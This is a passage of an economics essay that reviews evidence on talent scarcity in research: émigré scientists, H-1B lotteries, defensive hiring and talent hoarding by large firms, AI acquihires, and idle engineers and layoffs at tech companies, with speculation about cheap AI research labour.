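The number of papers is also a poor measure of new knowledge when journals have limited space. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had spent twenty years asking everyone in America who might know how to solve a certain problem. A Soviet visitor could help, because Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that type. A gain like this may not change the number of papers published. Borjas and Doran also looked at citations and found slightly more than expected, though again the difference could be due to chance. They conclude that America may have lost some theorems and gained a somewhat larger number of slightly more interesting ones.

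### Chemists who fled the Nazis

An earlier migration appears to have had the opposite result. In April 1933 the new German government began to dismiss Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Of 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of them found work in the United States.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares American patenting from 1920 to 1970 across 166 technical classes in which German academic chemists had been active. The émigrés had patents in 60 of them. After 1933, American inventors' patenting grew 31% more in those 60 classes than in the other 106. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom, so a second comparison used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. It gave a larger increase, 71%.

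This growth came almost entirely from newcomers to the field. Moser and colleagues examined 210,410 Americans who had taken out patents before 1933 and found that those most exposed to the émigrés became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent again. But each émigré class attracted about 58 more new American inventors a year, 35% more than it would have otherwise, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who patented jointly with the émigrés had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' fields.

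The direction of this result is more credible than its size. In one version of the estimate, each émigré class gained about 75 extra patents a year, or some 4,500 across all 60 classes. Some patents belong to several classes, but the effect is still very large for 26 professors who together received about ten patents a year at their most active. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were the visible part of a larger movement, and they identify 34 younger chemists who also came to America. Some of these fields may also have been growing for other reasons. The estimate shrinks most when the researchers allow for each class's earlier trend, and the collaborators' patenting rose fastest after 1940, when the war was also increasing demand for chemicals.

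### Why mathematics and chemistry differed

Like the chemists, the mathematicians knew things that Americans did not, as Diaconis's experience shows, so they brought more than competition. Both studies found that established researchers gained little.

The clearest difference is how easily each field could expand. A mathematician needed a university post and space in a journal, and both were scarce. A chemist could work for a company, and the patent office doesn't limit how many inventions it accepts each year. So the chemists' knowledge could attract new people, while in mathematics every post an émigré took was lost to a young American. In terms of the four meanings of "lacking problems", American mathematics had problems and people who could solve them but lacked money for posts, and when the number of posts is fixed, even a large supply of brilliant applicants mainly changes who holds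 them.

The findings differ partly because the studies covered different groups. Borjas and Doran focused on people who were already mathematicians in 1990, whereas Moser and colleagues counted every American inventor, including those who entered later. A chemistry study limited to established inventors would have found no benefit.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The same dismissals show the effect of a fall in supply. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings, since Allied bombing later destroyed some university departments and spared others. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the usual spread in output, and the damage lasted for decades. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

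This is the closest any of these studies comes to a direct test for a talent bottleneck, and the result supports one. The test is imperfect because Waldinger compared equal percentage changes rather than equal amounts of spending. The dismissed scientists were also far from average, and losing the most eminent did the most harm. A department's loss was not necessarily a loss to science, since the people it dismissed may have gone on working elsewhere.

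Waldinger's related work, which Moser and colleagues summarise, found that the scientists who stayed behind published about as much after losing their colleagues as before. The department's output stayed low because the people it hired afterwards were less able. Doctoral students in mathematics also suffered. In both Germany and America, eminent scientists seem to have mattered largely because of the people who joined the field or the department after them.

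Recent research suggests that the conclusion about buildings does not extend to specialised equipment. A university can buy ordinary laboratory equipment on the market, as Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out in *The returns to physical capital*. An earlier version of their study, *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, examined what happened to scientists after explosions, fires and floods at their institutions. Those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost equipment and materials built up over years for a particular line of research suffered a large and lasting fall in output. Losing specialised equipment is therefore much more like losing talent than losing a lecture hall, and a laboratory without it may gain little from extra researchers, whether human or machine.

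### What firms do with one more skilled worker

American visa lotteries are the closest this subject comes to a controlled trial. The H-1B visa lets a firm employ a particular foreign graduate for three years, and the firm can then apply to renew it. Companies can obtain up to 65,000 of these visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. When applications exceed the limit, the government has chosen among them at random, so winning and losing firms should otherwise be alike.

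Doran, Gelber and Isen (2021), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, matched the visa lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years with tax and patent records. Each extra visa displaced about 1.5 other workers, so the winning firm became smaller. The visas had no significant effect on patents, though there was some evidence that they raised profits. Most applications were for "systems analysis and programming", but the salaries were closest to those of computer support staff and technicians.

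In *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite for the April 2007 lottery. Each visa increased a firm's workforce by 0.83 people, and the increase lasted at least five years. Firms that won all their applications were 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive than firms that lost them all. They found similar effects on size and survival in the 2020 lotteries.

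Start-ups gained the most. Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2021), in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, studied young companies that applied for 2.5 visas on average. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's visa success rate raised its chance of getting outside funding in the next three years by 4.4 percentage points, increased its patents by 5.8%, and made a successful sale or stock-market listing 14% more likely. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* also links lower success rates to poorer survival among young technology firms.

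Much of the disagreement comes from which firms took part. In the lotteries that Doran and colleagues used, the government held the draw only among applications that arrived on the day the limit was reached. By then, 63% of the firms in the main 2005 lottery had obtained at least one visa that year, and the average firm had almost 19. In the April 2007 lottery that Mahajan and colleagues used, applications exceeded the limit immediately, so every firm had to enter the draw. Their study therefore measured what happens when a firm may get no foreign specialist, while Doran and colleagues mostly measured the effect of one more.

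Dimmock and colleagues add that a firm is unlikely to leave its most important application until the last day. They also note that one of the earlier lotteries awarded only about 150 visas, to 3.8% of applicants, while another approved 98%, so the first had few winners to compare and the second had few losers. The estimates conflict less than the headline results suggest. Doran and colleagues also estimated that each visa in the 2007 lottery added 0.36 workers, with a margin of error that includes the figure of 0.83.

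A falling marginal product would explain these results. In firms with fewer than ten employees, each visa added one whole worker, and in larger firms the effect was much smaller. A start-up that cannot find its second engineer is held back by a lack of talent, while a company that has just hired 19 foreign specialists probably isn't, or can at least find a substitute for the twentieth. Because a firm that loses the visa lottery can hire somebody else, winners and losers may invent equally often. That would mean the foreign worker was replaceable, but the firm may still have needed someone to do the job.

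Mahajan and colleagues also found that more than half of the added workers had no degree, and only about 0.3 were immigrant graduates. Revenue rose roughly in proportion to employment, and they could not establish that revenue per worker had changed. The firms did more of their existing work, which is valuable but different from inventing things faster.

Firms may also want these visas to save on wages. A later paper by Borjas, as reported in Dallas Express' *Economic Paper Argues H-1B Wage Gap Justifies High Fees For Employers*, used data from 2021 to 2024 and found that H-1B workers earn substantially less than comparable Americans, which saves an employer nearly $100,000 per worker over six years. This fits the higher profits and unchanged patenting that Doran and colleagues found, but it does not explain the gain in funding among start-ups, which was concentrated in firms that offered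 more than the usual wage for the job.

Researchers will find it harder to repeat these comparisons with new data. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026), the H-1B lottery now favours the highest-paid workers, and far fewer people are entering it. Winners and losers will therefore differ in pay from the start.

### Talent that never reached research

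Visa lotteries concern people whom an employer has already found, and many others never get that far. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, linked the patents of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records. Children of the richest 1% of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of this gap. Exposure to inventors seems to matter a great deal. Girls who grew up in places with many female inventors in a particular technology were more likely to invent in it themselves, but male inventors there had no such effect on them. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families, America would have four times as many inventors. Bell and colleagues call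 the missing inventors "lost Einsteins".

Their finding partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. The sceptics are right that much ability goes unused. But it goes unused long before any employer could mismanage it, so a laboratory that wants more inventors may be short of them. Four times as many inventors might not produce four times as many inventions, because if they had to compete for a fixed number of posts, as the mathematicians did, many would displace one another.

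Better use of people has made a measurable difference to the whole economy. In 1960, 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men; by 2010 the figure was 62%. In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (2019), Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow assume that innate talent for each occupation is distributed equally across race and sex, and attribute differences in occupational choice to discrimination, unequal schooling or social norms. They estimate that the decline of these barriers explains 20% to 40% of the growth in market output per person from 1960 to 2010. The estimate depends on their model's assumptions, but it is still the best evidence that moving people to work that suits them can matter as much as adding more people.

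Able people may also choose the wrong work because it pays better. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Allocation of Talent* (1991) that the most able choose occupations where they can apply their ability on a large scale and keep much of what it earns. In some countries and periods this means founding a company that makes something new, and in others it means "rent-seeking", or work that transfers wealth from others without creating any. When they compared countries, an extra ten percentage points of students in engineering went with annual growth about 0.5 percentage points higher, and the same increase in law with growth about 0.3 points lower. Such comparisons cannot establish the cause, since a fast-growing country also needs more engineers. But the mechanism is plausible, and the pay that attracts inventors to large firms may be a present-day example.

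The same problem would arise with cheap AI, because its owners would still use it for the work that pays. If both sides in a lawsuit can afford a thousand times as much legal analysis, both may buy it without either gaining an advantage.

### From a few newcomers to cheap thinking

All these experiments were small. The Soviet émigrés added about 1% to the number of American mathematicians, the chemistry study follows 26 professors, and the visa studies estimate the effect of a single worker. They can show what happens when an organisation or a field gets slightly more talent, but not what would happen if it had a thousand times as much.

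Thinking also didn't become much cheaper in any of these cases. The émigrés needed salaries, so universities and firms hired them for work that was already worth a person's pay. If the price falls by 90%, people will also pay for work that nobody would commission today, such as checking every published proof or trying the thousand least promising compounds. No migration has made research cheap enough to test whether such work is worth much. Lotteries can't be used to measure the effect of a general fall in price either, because they compare winners with losers, and everybody can buy cheap AI. A winning start-up's advantage might disappear once its losing rival has the same help, or both might grow.

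Some of the trouble in mathematics arose because researchers needed professorships, and some left the subject for Wall Street when they could not get one. AI does not need a professorship, but it may compete with people for the readers and laboratories that research still needs.

The Soviet case also shows that available knowledge can go unused. Many Soviet papers were available in English translation long before 1990, but Americans often ignored them. In January 1962 NASA announced the discovery of a radiation belt around the Earth that Soviet rockets had found in 1959 and that translated journals had since described. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians cited old Soviet papers about 40% more often than the earlier trend would suggest. An AI system that had read all the translations could have spotted the radiation belt at once, but whether anyone at NASA would have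 asked it or acted on the answer would have depended on the organisation.

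## Inventors in large firms: are they hired to invent or to be kept from rivals?

A firm that would not gain from a good idea may ignore it, or hire the inventor at high pay to keep the idea from a competitor. If this is common, start-ups are short of talent partly because established firms hire people they do not need.

American inventors increasingly work at large, established firms. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, linked 3.6 million patents to the employment records of about 760,000 inventors. The share of inventors working at firms at least 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees rose from 49% in 2000 to 57% in 2016, while the share at firms no more than five years old fell from 14% to 7.5%. Inventors also became 44% less likely to start a company in a given year.

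### What inventors do after a large firm hires them

Akcigit and Goldschlag paired each inventor who joined a young firm with a similar one who joined an incumbent. The two were about the same age, changed jobs in the same quarter and sector, and had similar records in each of the previous four years, but their records diverged after the move.

| Measure | Incumbents' hires compared with young firms' hires |
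|---|---|
| Earnings | 12.6% higher |
| Successful patent applications | 6% lower |
| Citations from later patents | 11.9% lower |
| Citations per application | 11.3% lower |
| Share of citations that go to the firm's own patents | 37.7% higher |

Citations from later patents roughly measure an invention's importance. Patents that mostly cite the same firm's earlier patents tend to be small improvements on its existing products. So the incumbents' hires earned more, invented slightly less, and did less original work.

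The evidence does not support some innocent explanations. Promotion to management is not the reason, because a smaller share of inventors were managers at incumbents (23%) than at young firms (31%). Large firms have more of their own patents to cite, but in a simulation this accounted for only about a tenth of the difference in self-citation. The results were also similar for inventors who stayed with the firm that hired them.

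Akcigit and Goldschlag say that their estimates are not causal. An inventor who picks a start-up may have an original idea to pursue that another with the same record lacks. Choo (2026), in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, adds that employment records cannot show what an inventor would have produced elsewhere, since a smaller firm might have lacked the equipment for the work.

The difference in output is also modest. After changing jobs, inventors patented about 21% less at young firms and 27% less at incumbents. Some decline is expected because the comparison includes only people who had patented recently. If some of the incumbents' hires did nothing and the rest patented as much as those at young firms, about one hire in thirteen would have to be idle to produce the whole gap. Large firms therefore cannot be paying most of their new inventors to do nothing, though they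 may be giving many of them duller work.

### Why a firm might pay for an idea it will not use

Suppose a firm earns $100 million from a product, and an inventor has an idea for a better one that would earn $130 million but cost $50 million to develop. A newcomer would gain $80 million by developing it, but the established firm would lose $20 million, because the new product would replace the old one and add only $30 million in revenue. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect because part of what an incumbent earns from an invention replaces profits it already had.

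The replacement effect alone would only make the established firm ignore the idea. Akcigit and Goldschlag's model adds the threat from the newcomer. If the newcomer develops the product, the established firm loses its $100 million, so it will pay the inventor up to that amount to prevent this. The newcomer can't offer more than $80 million. If the firm and the inventor have equal bargaining power, the inventor joins the established firm for $90 million, and nobody develops the idea. Without the established firm's offer, the inventor would earn $40 million from the newcomer and the product would reach the market.

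The model fits the combination of higher pay and lower output, but it applies only to some ideas. If development cost less than $30 million, the established firm would develop the product itself, and if it cost more than $130 million, nobody would. The established firm would also develop an invention good enough to triple its earnings. It therefore has most reason to shelve modest improvements that are expensive to develop. The model also has only one inventor and one possible newcomer in each market. If ten other people were likely to have the same idea, the firm would have to hire all of them.

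### Making researchers too expensive for rivals

An incumbent can also hold back its rivals while keeping its own researchers fully occupied. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) models "defensive hiring", in which a firm hires researchers partly to make them more expensive for everyone else.

In the model, the incumbent first sets the wage for researchers in its industry. Each potential entrant, which needs one researcher, then decides whether to compete at that wage, and the incumbent employs all the other researchers who want to work in the industry. Finally, the research succeeds or fails. If an entrant succeeds, it takes over the market and the incumbent earns nothing.

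A high wage can protect the incumbent by deterring start-ups, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a successful start-up would make $50 million after the costs of entering the market. If a researcher costs $500,000, a project is worth trying when its chance of success is at least 1%. If the incumbent pushes the wage up to $1 million, the project needs a 2% chance. Ten start-ups with chances between these two figures, averaging 1.5%, would then drop out, and the incumbent's risk of losing its market would fall by about 15 percentage points. If the market is worth $200 million to the incumbent, this protection is worth about $30 million.

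The incumbent had ten researchers at $500,000 each. It now has to pay $1 million each to those ten and to the ten whom the start-ups no longer want, so its wage bill rises from $5 million to $20 million. The extra $15 million buys $30 million of protection, so it is worth spending even if the ten additional researchers never invent anything.

But suppose the higher wage also attracts forty researchers from other industries. If the incumbent doesn't hire them, the wage will fall again and the start-ups will return. Hiring them adds another $40 million to the wage bill, which makes the protection cost more than it is worth. Defensive hiring therefore works only when the supply of researchers is inelastic, meaning that higher pay attracts few new ones.

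In simplified notation, the incumbent's best wage is:

w = m − (n − d) ÷ s

Here m is the profit that one more researcher's inventions would bring the firm, and n is the number of researchers it employs, all of whom get any raise. d is the protection the firm gains from raising the wage by one dollar, and s is the number of extra researchers it must hire to sustain that raise. When n is larger than d, the cost of paying everyone more outweighs the protection, so the firm hires fewer researchers and pays them less than they add. When d is larger, the firm hires too many and pays them too much. If supply is very elastic, s is very large, the last term is close to zero, and the firm pays researchers about what their inventions are worth to it.

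Defensive hiring is most attractive when inventions are small, entry is expensive and many start-ups are close to breaking even. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that this is more likely when ideas are getting harder to find. Defensive hiring slows progress only if the researchers are less likely to succeed at the incumbent than at the start-ups that dropped out. These researchers may still invent things, so a busy laboratory doesn't prove that the firm hired everyone in it to invent.

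### How scarce are researchers, and does it matter?

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues studied how researchers respond to rewards by counting the inventors who applied for American patents in each field of technology from 1970 to 2019. They estimated the value of the patents from movements in their owners' share prices. When the expected reward in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors working in it rose by only 0.14%. The figure was 0.17% before 1996 and 0.07% afterwards. The response over ten years was larger, but still no more than about 0.3%. Specialisation is a plausible reason for the weak response, since a biologist cannot become a computer scientist in a year.

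These estimates assume that an inventor's reward rises in proportion to the patent's value. If shareholders get most of the gain, inventors may be quite responsive to pay and still appear not to be. In a second estimate, based on wages, a 1% rise in researchers' pay went with 2.6% more researchers, but this is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or 7%. The same method gave an implausible 20% for other occupations. Researchers seem to move less readily than other workers, though it is unclear by how much.

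In the model, when an industry's incumbents spend more on research, the industry has fewer new firms, longer-lived incumbents and slower growth in total factor productivity. All three patterns appear in the American data, and all are stronger in industries where the supply of researchers is inelastic. The three patterns alone are weak evidence for the model, because an industry running out of good ideas would look much the same. Its large firms would have to spend more on research to improve their products, and few newcomers would see an opportunity.

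The link with inelastic supply is more informative, since a lack of ideas would not obviously produce it. But it appears only when Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measure supply by how inventors respond within a year. When they use a ten-year response, the link disappears or reverses. They infer that incumbents react to short-run conditions. The link could also be due to chance, as the two measures of supply are almost unrelated across industries.

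Even if the theory is right, the damage may be small. In a version of the model fitted to the American economy, reducing the elasticity of supply from 0.17 to 0.07 raised incumbents' share of researchers from 48% to 55%, and researchers' pay premium over other workers from 12% to 18%. But annual growth fell only from 1.30% to 1.27%, whereas making good ideas rarer among entrants reduced growth to 0.96%. These results assume that incumbents are much worse at research than the entrants they keep out.

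Evidence from local labour markets counts against the idea that large firms aim their hiring at particular rivals. Boston University's *Competing for Talent* (2025) finds that large firms make it harder for nearby start-ups to grow, but that the effect is weaker when the two are in similar businesses. If the hiring were defensive, it should hurt close competitors most. However, a similar large firm may also help a start-up, for example with training, ideas or finance, and this could hide some of the harm.

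Large firms may also hire too few inventors. Lehr (2026), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, estimates that they hold down inventors' pay by employing fewer of them, and that the largest employers have the most power to do so. Economists call this power monopsony, and it corresponds to the case in the wage formula where n is larger than d. Lehr calculates that it reduces American growth by 0.12 percentage points a year and lowers welfare as much as an 8% cut in consumption would.

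The high pay that Akcigit and Goldschlag found at incumbents does not rule this out, because a large firm can pay more than a start-up and still pay less than the inventor is worth to it. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that the study's earnings records miss part of what employers offer, such as shares that may become valuable later. Start-ups often pay partly in shares, so the true difference may be smaller than 12.6%.

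The two theories support opposite policies. If incumbents hire too many researchers, a government should tax their research and subsidise newcomers, as Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues recommend, but if they hire too few, it should pay them to hire more. The motive for hiring could differ between industries, and neither theory requires researchers to be idle.

### Buying a team before a rival does

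An acquihire is the purchase of a start-up mainly to obtain its staff. In 2010, Facebook bought Drop.io, a popular file-sharing service, closed it and hired its chief executive. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025), which mentions this case, argues that such deals can waste talent if the buyer fears that a competitor would make better use of the team, even when the start-up itself is no threat to the buyer.

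In one model, either of two rival firms could buy a start-up that operates in a different market from theirs. The start-up's team may suit a firm well or badly, and only that firm knows which. One of the firms discovers the start-up first.

Suppose this firm earns $100 million and the start-up is worth $10 million on its own. The team suits the firm badly and would raise its profits only to $106 million, so buying the start-up for $10 million would leave the firm $4 million worse off. But if the team suits the rival well and the rival buys it, the firm's profits will fall to $80 million. Buying the start-up to avoid that $20 million loss pays if the chance of a good match with the rival is at least 20%. The firm then buys a team that would have been more productive at the rival or on its own.

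The danger of hoarding is greatest when a dominant firm faces a challenger and finds start-ups before anybody else. Benkert and colleagues show that the danger shrinks when both firms bid at the same time, because the firm that can best use the team will usually pay the most. It also shrinks when the start-up can demand a high price, and it disappears when there are very many competitors, because each then has little to lose from one rival's success. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often hoarding happens.

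In AI, large companies have often hired a firm's staff without buying the whole firm. Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its chief executive and a few of its top researchers (Haekens 2026, *Reverse Acquihires in AI*). Scale AI cut 200 jobs the following month. When Microsoft hired staff from the start-up Inflection, the British competition authority treated the deal as a merger. ProMarket argues that such deals can remove a competitor entirely, because an AI start-up may have little besides its team to compete with.

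That is true of some start-ups, but another company that Haekens discusses stopped developing its own models because it could not afford to train them. If the team would have faced the same problem, the deal moved them to a firm with the computing power they lacked. They may have achieved more there, even if their new employer's motives were partly defensive.

Hiring people also does not guarantee that they will stay. Top researchers keep moving between the leading AI laboratories despite enormous pay, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). To keep them from a rival, a firm has to go on outbidding that rival for as long as their skills are scarce.

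### Do firms keep researchers idle?

Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian make the strongest accusation in their working paper *Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation*, arguing that large firms keep some frontier researchers idle so that challengers can't employ them. Their evidence is what happened after a US Supreme Court decision weakened patent protection for software. A firm that can no longer rely on patents to stop imitators has more reason to keep the people who could help those imitators. Choo reports that monthly net hiring at the affected firms rose by 0.31 percentage points, mostly because fewer people left. If that lasted a year, a firm would have almost 4% more of these workers than it otherwise would.

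The International Center for Law and Economics, a research organisation, published a reply, *Gotta Catch ’Em All?*, on Truth on the Market. It accepts that the firms retained more skilled workers after their patents became weaker, but objects that the data show nothing else. It argues that the claims about idle researchers, excluded rivals and lost discoveries all come from assumptions in Wu and Qian's model, and that ordinary good management could produce the same figures.

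The objection is sound. A firm with weaker patents depends more on knowledge that only its employees have, and it may keep them because it needs their work. Choo adds that the court's decision may have changed which of the firm's own projects were profitable. Researchers who stay for a few years may later use what they learned to found companies, so less movement now doesn't necessarily mean fewer start-ups overall.

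Choo proposes a better test, which compares employers when their competitors start to want a certain kind of researcher. Some employers have the money and equipment to start new projects for the researchers they already have, and others do not. If the employers without these resources keep just as many researchers but start no projects, hoarding becomes a more likely explanation. The test requires knowing what each researcher was working on, and patents and employment records alone are not enough for this. Even with that information, anyone running the test would have to show that a rival had a workable project for the same people.

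Able people may also be in the wrong jobs because other employers don't know how good they are. In *Reveal or Conceal?* (2023), Alice Wu studied computer scientists with doctorates, whose conference papers let other employers judge their work. When an employee's work is secret, the employer knows more about its quality than competitors do. It has little reason to offer an excellent researcher a rise if no rival will make a better offer, and the researcher may stay in a job where they are less useful. This looks like hoarding from outside, but the firm may not be trying to weaken a competitor.

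Public evidence of ability seems to affect who moves. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that many AI researchers moved to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing papers at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these firms better than it predicted a move to a university. The firms were evidently recruiting people whose ability was already visible, which fits Altman's remark that some companies chase well-known names.

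In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that those who moved to industry published less but patented more. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, and a growing share of AI researchers work for large, established firms. The rise in patents makes widespread idleness unlikely, but this evidence compares companies with universities, which have less reason to patent, and doesn't compare large firms with small ones.

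Patents are also a poor record of what company researchers do. A patent makes the invention public, so a firm may prefer to keep a new manufacturing process or a method for training AI models secret. An engineer who makes a search engine 1% more efficient may save its owner a lot of money without producing anything to patent. Large firms gain more from such work because they apply each improvement on a larger scale. Some of the 6% gap in patent applications could therefore reflect useful work that outsiders cannot count.

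The evidence supports a mild version of the accusation. Large firms seem to direct inventors towards less original work, and they have good reasons to neglect inventions that threaten their own products. Nobody has yet shown that they employ large numbers of researchers mainly to keep them from rivals.

### If research labour became abundant

Cheap AI researchers would remove the main condition for defensive hiring. In the earlier example, the incumbent could afford to double the wage as long as few extra researchers appeared. But if a supplier can run as many copies of a model as customers will pay for, an incumbent trying to double the price would have to buy every extra copy that came onto the market. In the formula, s grows without limit, so the last term disappears.

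The lower price of talent matters as well as its elastic supply. If a researcher costs $5,000 instead of $500,000, a start-up that could gain $50 million from an idea can justify trying it with a 0.01% chance of success, rather than needing 1%. Many more people could then challenge an incumbent, at least in fields such as software, where trying an idea requires little else. A large firm would also gain less from hiring an inventor to suppress an idea if a start-up's AI might come up with it a week later.

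How large firms respond to cheap AI might depend on why they hire researchers now. A firm that hires defensively, to keep researchers from rivals, would lose its reason to employ the surplus ones. A firm that keeps its staff small to hold down wages, as in Lehr's account, could use AI to expand its research without raising anybody's pay. If the second motive is more common, incumbents would gain more from cheap research labour than the theory of defensive hiring suggests.

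The replacement effect would remain, but it would stop fewer ideas. In the example of the $130 million product, the established firm refuses to spend $50 million to earn an extra $30 million. If AI cuts the development cost to $20 million, the firm gains $10 million by going ahead. AI could cut the cost that far if most of it is programming or design. If the money goes on factories or clinical trials, AI will save little, and the firm will still prefer its old product.

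All this assumes that newcomers can obtain AI on similar terms. An incumbent that controls the best models could refuse to supply its competitors. But Benkert and colleagues point out that a firm that buys technology it can't use well can license it to somebody who can, and both gain, whereas it can't license its employees. By that logic, the owner of a model should rent it to almost everybody.

A supplier that competes directly with the newcomer is the exception. In the same example, the newcomer would gain $80 million from its product and the incumbent would lose $100 million, so the newcomer could not pay the incumbent enough to make a licence worthwhile. An incumbent that owned an AI model would therefore refuse to license it to the newcomer, though this would do little harm if several other suppliers offered comparable models. Data may be harder to replace, since a newcomer cannot easily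 buy twenty years of records about an incumbent's customers.

Computing power could also play the role that researchers play in the wage-setting model. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so for a time the supply of computing power is nearly fixed. A firm that buys a large part of it raises the price for everyone else, just as the incumbent in the model raises wages by hiring researchers. A start-up might then be unable to afford the computers needed to run an AI researcher, even if the AI researcher were cheap in principle.

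## Inside large technology firms: idle staff, layoffs and very high pay

Staff accounts, attempts to measure programmers' output and mass layoffs show more about what engineers at large technology firms do all day than patents and employment records, which show little. Some of this evidence suggests that the firms have more able people than useful work, yet the same firms have offered a few AI researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each.

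### Claims of "fake work"

In March 2023 the investor Keith Rabois said that Google and Meta had hired thousands of people mainly to look bigger, and had only "fake work" to give them. A former Meta employee said in a video that the company had put her in a group with almost nothing to do. Such accounts show that some people were idle, but not how many. They may also give a skewed picture, because Rabois invests in start-ups, which compete with Google and Meta for engineers, and employees with plenty to do rarely make videos about it.

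Employers' own admissions are better evidence. Jack Dorsey runs Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. In February 2026, he said that Block had over-hired during the pandemic because he had built a separate organisation for each product (Payment Expert, 2026). Two teams doing the same job may both be busy all day, even though the company needs only one. Block knew what problems it had to solve, but it paid two teams to solve some of them.

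Even this admission is hard to reconcile with Block's accounts. The company's finance chief told Fortune (2026) that gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed roughly there as the workforce grew from a few thousand to 13,000. If most of the new employees had been idle, the figure should have fallen. But Block also bought other companies in those years, and their profits could have hidden a decline.

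### The engineers who do "virtually nothing"

The best-known figure on idle staff comes from Yegor Denisov-Blanch, a researcher at Stanford University. In late 2024 he announced on Twitter that about 9.5% of more than 50,000 software engineers at hundreds of companies did virtually nothing. He called them "ghost engineers".

The companies had given his team access to their private code. Programmers submit their work in batches called commits, and the team's model grades each commit, for example by estimating how long it would take to write. Ghost engineers are those whose measured output is less than a tenth of the median engineer's. *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (Denisov-Blanch, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's estimates of working time correlated closely with those of human experts, at 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

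Jellyfish's *Are 10% of Devs Actually “Ghost Engineers”?* objects that the team built the model on only 70 commits, all in Java, by 18 engineers. The correlation for how easy the code would be to maintain was as low as 0.30. The article's more important objection is that the model misses work that never appears in a commit. An engineer who designs systems, trains junior colleagues or works in code that the researchers cannot see may therefore look like a ghost engineer. Jellyfish sells a rival way of measuring engineers, but this objection is sound regardless, because grading errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of commits, while work outside commits is missing every time.

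Denisov-Blanch told 404 Media, in *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?*, that companies identify people with such duties so that the team can exclude them. When the team asks about a suspected ghost, some companies say the person is fine, and others are very surprised. The check is sensible, but outsiders need to know how often companies gave each answer. The blog post *Engagement* (2024) accuses him of dodging questions about his methods and refusing to share data. Stanford's *Software Engineering Productivity Research* now covers more than 120,000 engineers, but none of the four publications it lists is about ghost engineers.

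Even if 9.5% of engineers do produce nothing, putting them to work would raise output by only about 10%, assuming all engineers would be equally productive. That does not support the idea that large firms waste most of their talent. The number also does not show that the firms had nothing for the idle engineers to do. Denisov-Blanch describes people who secretly hold a second job, or who work a few hours a day from home because nobody checks. Those are failures of supervision, which can happen even in a firm with plenty of good problems to solve.

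### Layoffs as tests

If a firm's surplus staff contribute nothing, it should be able to dismiss them without losing anything. Several large layoffs look like tests of this.

| Company | Change in staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, October 2022 to April 2023 | From just under 8,000 to about 1,500 | Advertising revenue down by about half |
| Meta, September 2022 to December 2023 | From about 87,000 to about 67,000 | Revenue up 16% in 2023 |
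| Block, from February 2026 | From more than 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 | Gross profit up 22% in the third quarter |
| Meta, spring 2026 | About 8,000 jobs cut, or 10% | Revenue up 26% in the third quarter |

Twitter made by far the deepest cut. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and by the figures he gave the BBC the following April, it had kept about a fifth of its staff. The service kept running and even gained features, such as longer posts, though in March 2023 one small change broke links and images across the site. Many advertisers left because of what appeared on the platform and how Musk behaved, not because there were too few programmers. But Musk had also dismissed many of the people who dealt with harmful posts, so the cuts may have caused some of the lost revenue. Twitter is good evidence that a company can keep an existing website running after such a cut. It also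 suggests that a mature product may offer little further work worth a person's salary, but it doesn't show what the dismissed engineers could have built under an owner with other plans.

Meta's cuts of 2022 and 2023 are more informative about how firms choose their work. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in March 2023 that many things had gone faster since the first round of layoffs, and that he had underestimated the indirect costs of low-priority projects. A minor project takes up the time of people outside its team, who must review it, attend its meetings and support it, so its staff can reduce the firm's total output even if they work hard. This supports the view that Meta had failed to tell which problems mattered, or to act on what it knew. However, Zuckerberg was defending his own decision, and the 16% rise in revenue is weak evidence for his account, because the advertising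 market recovered that year and would have raised Meta's sales even without the cuts.

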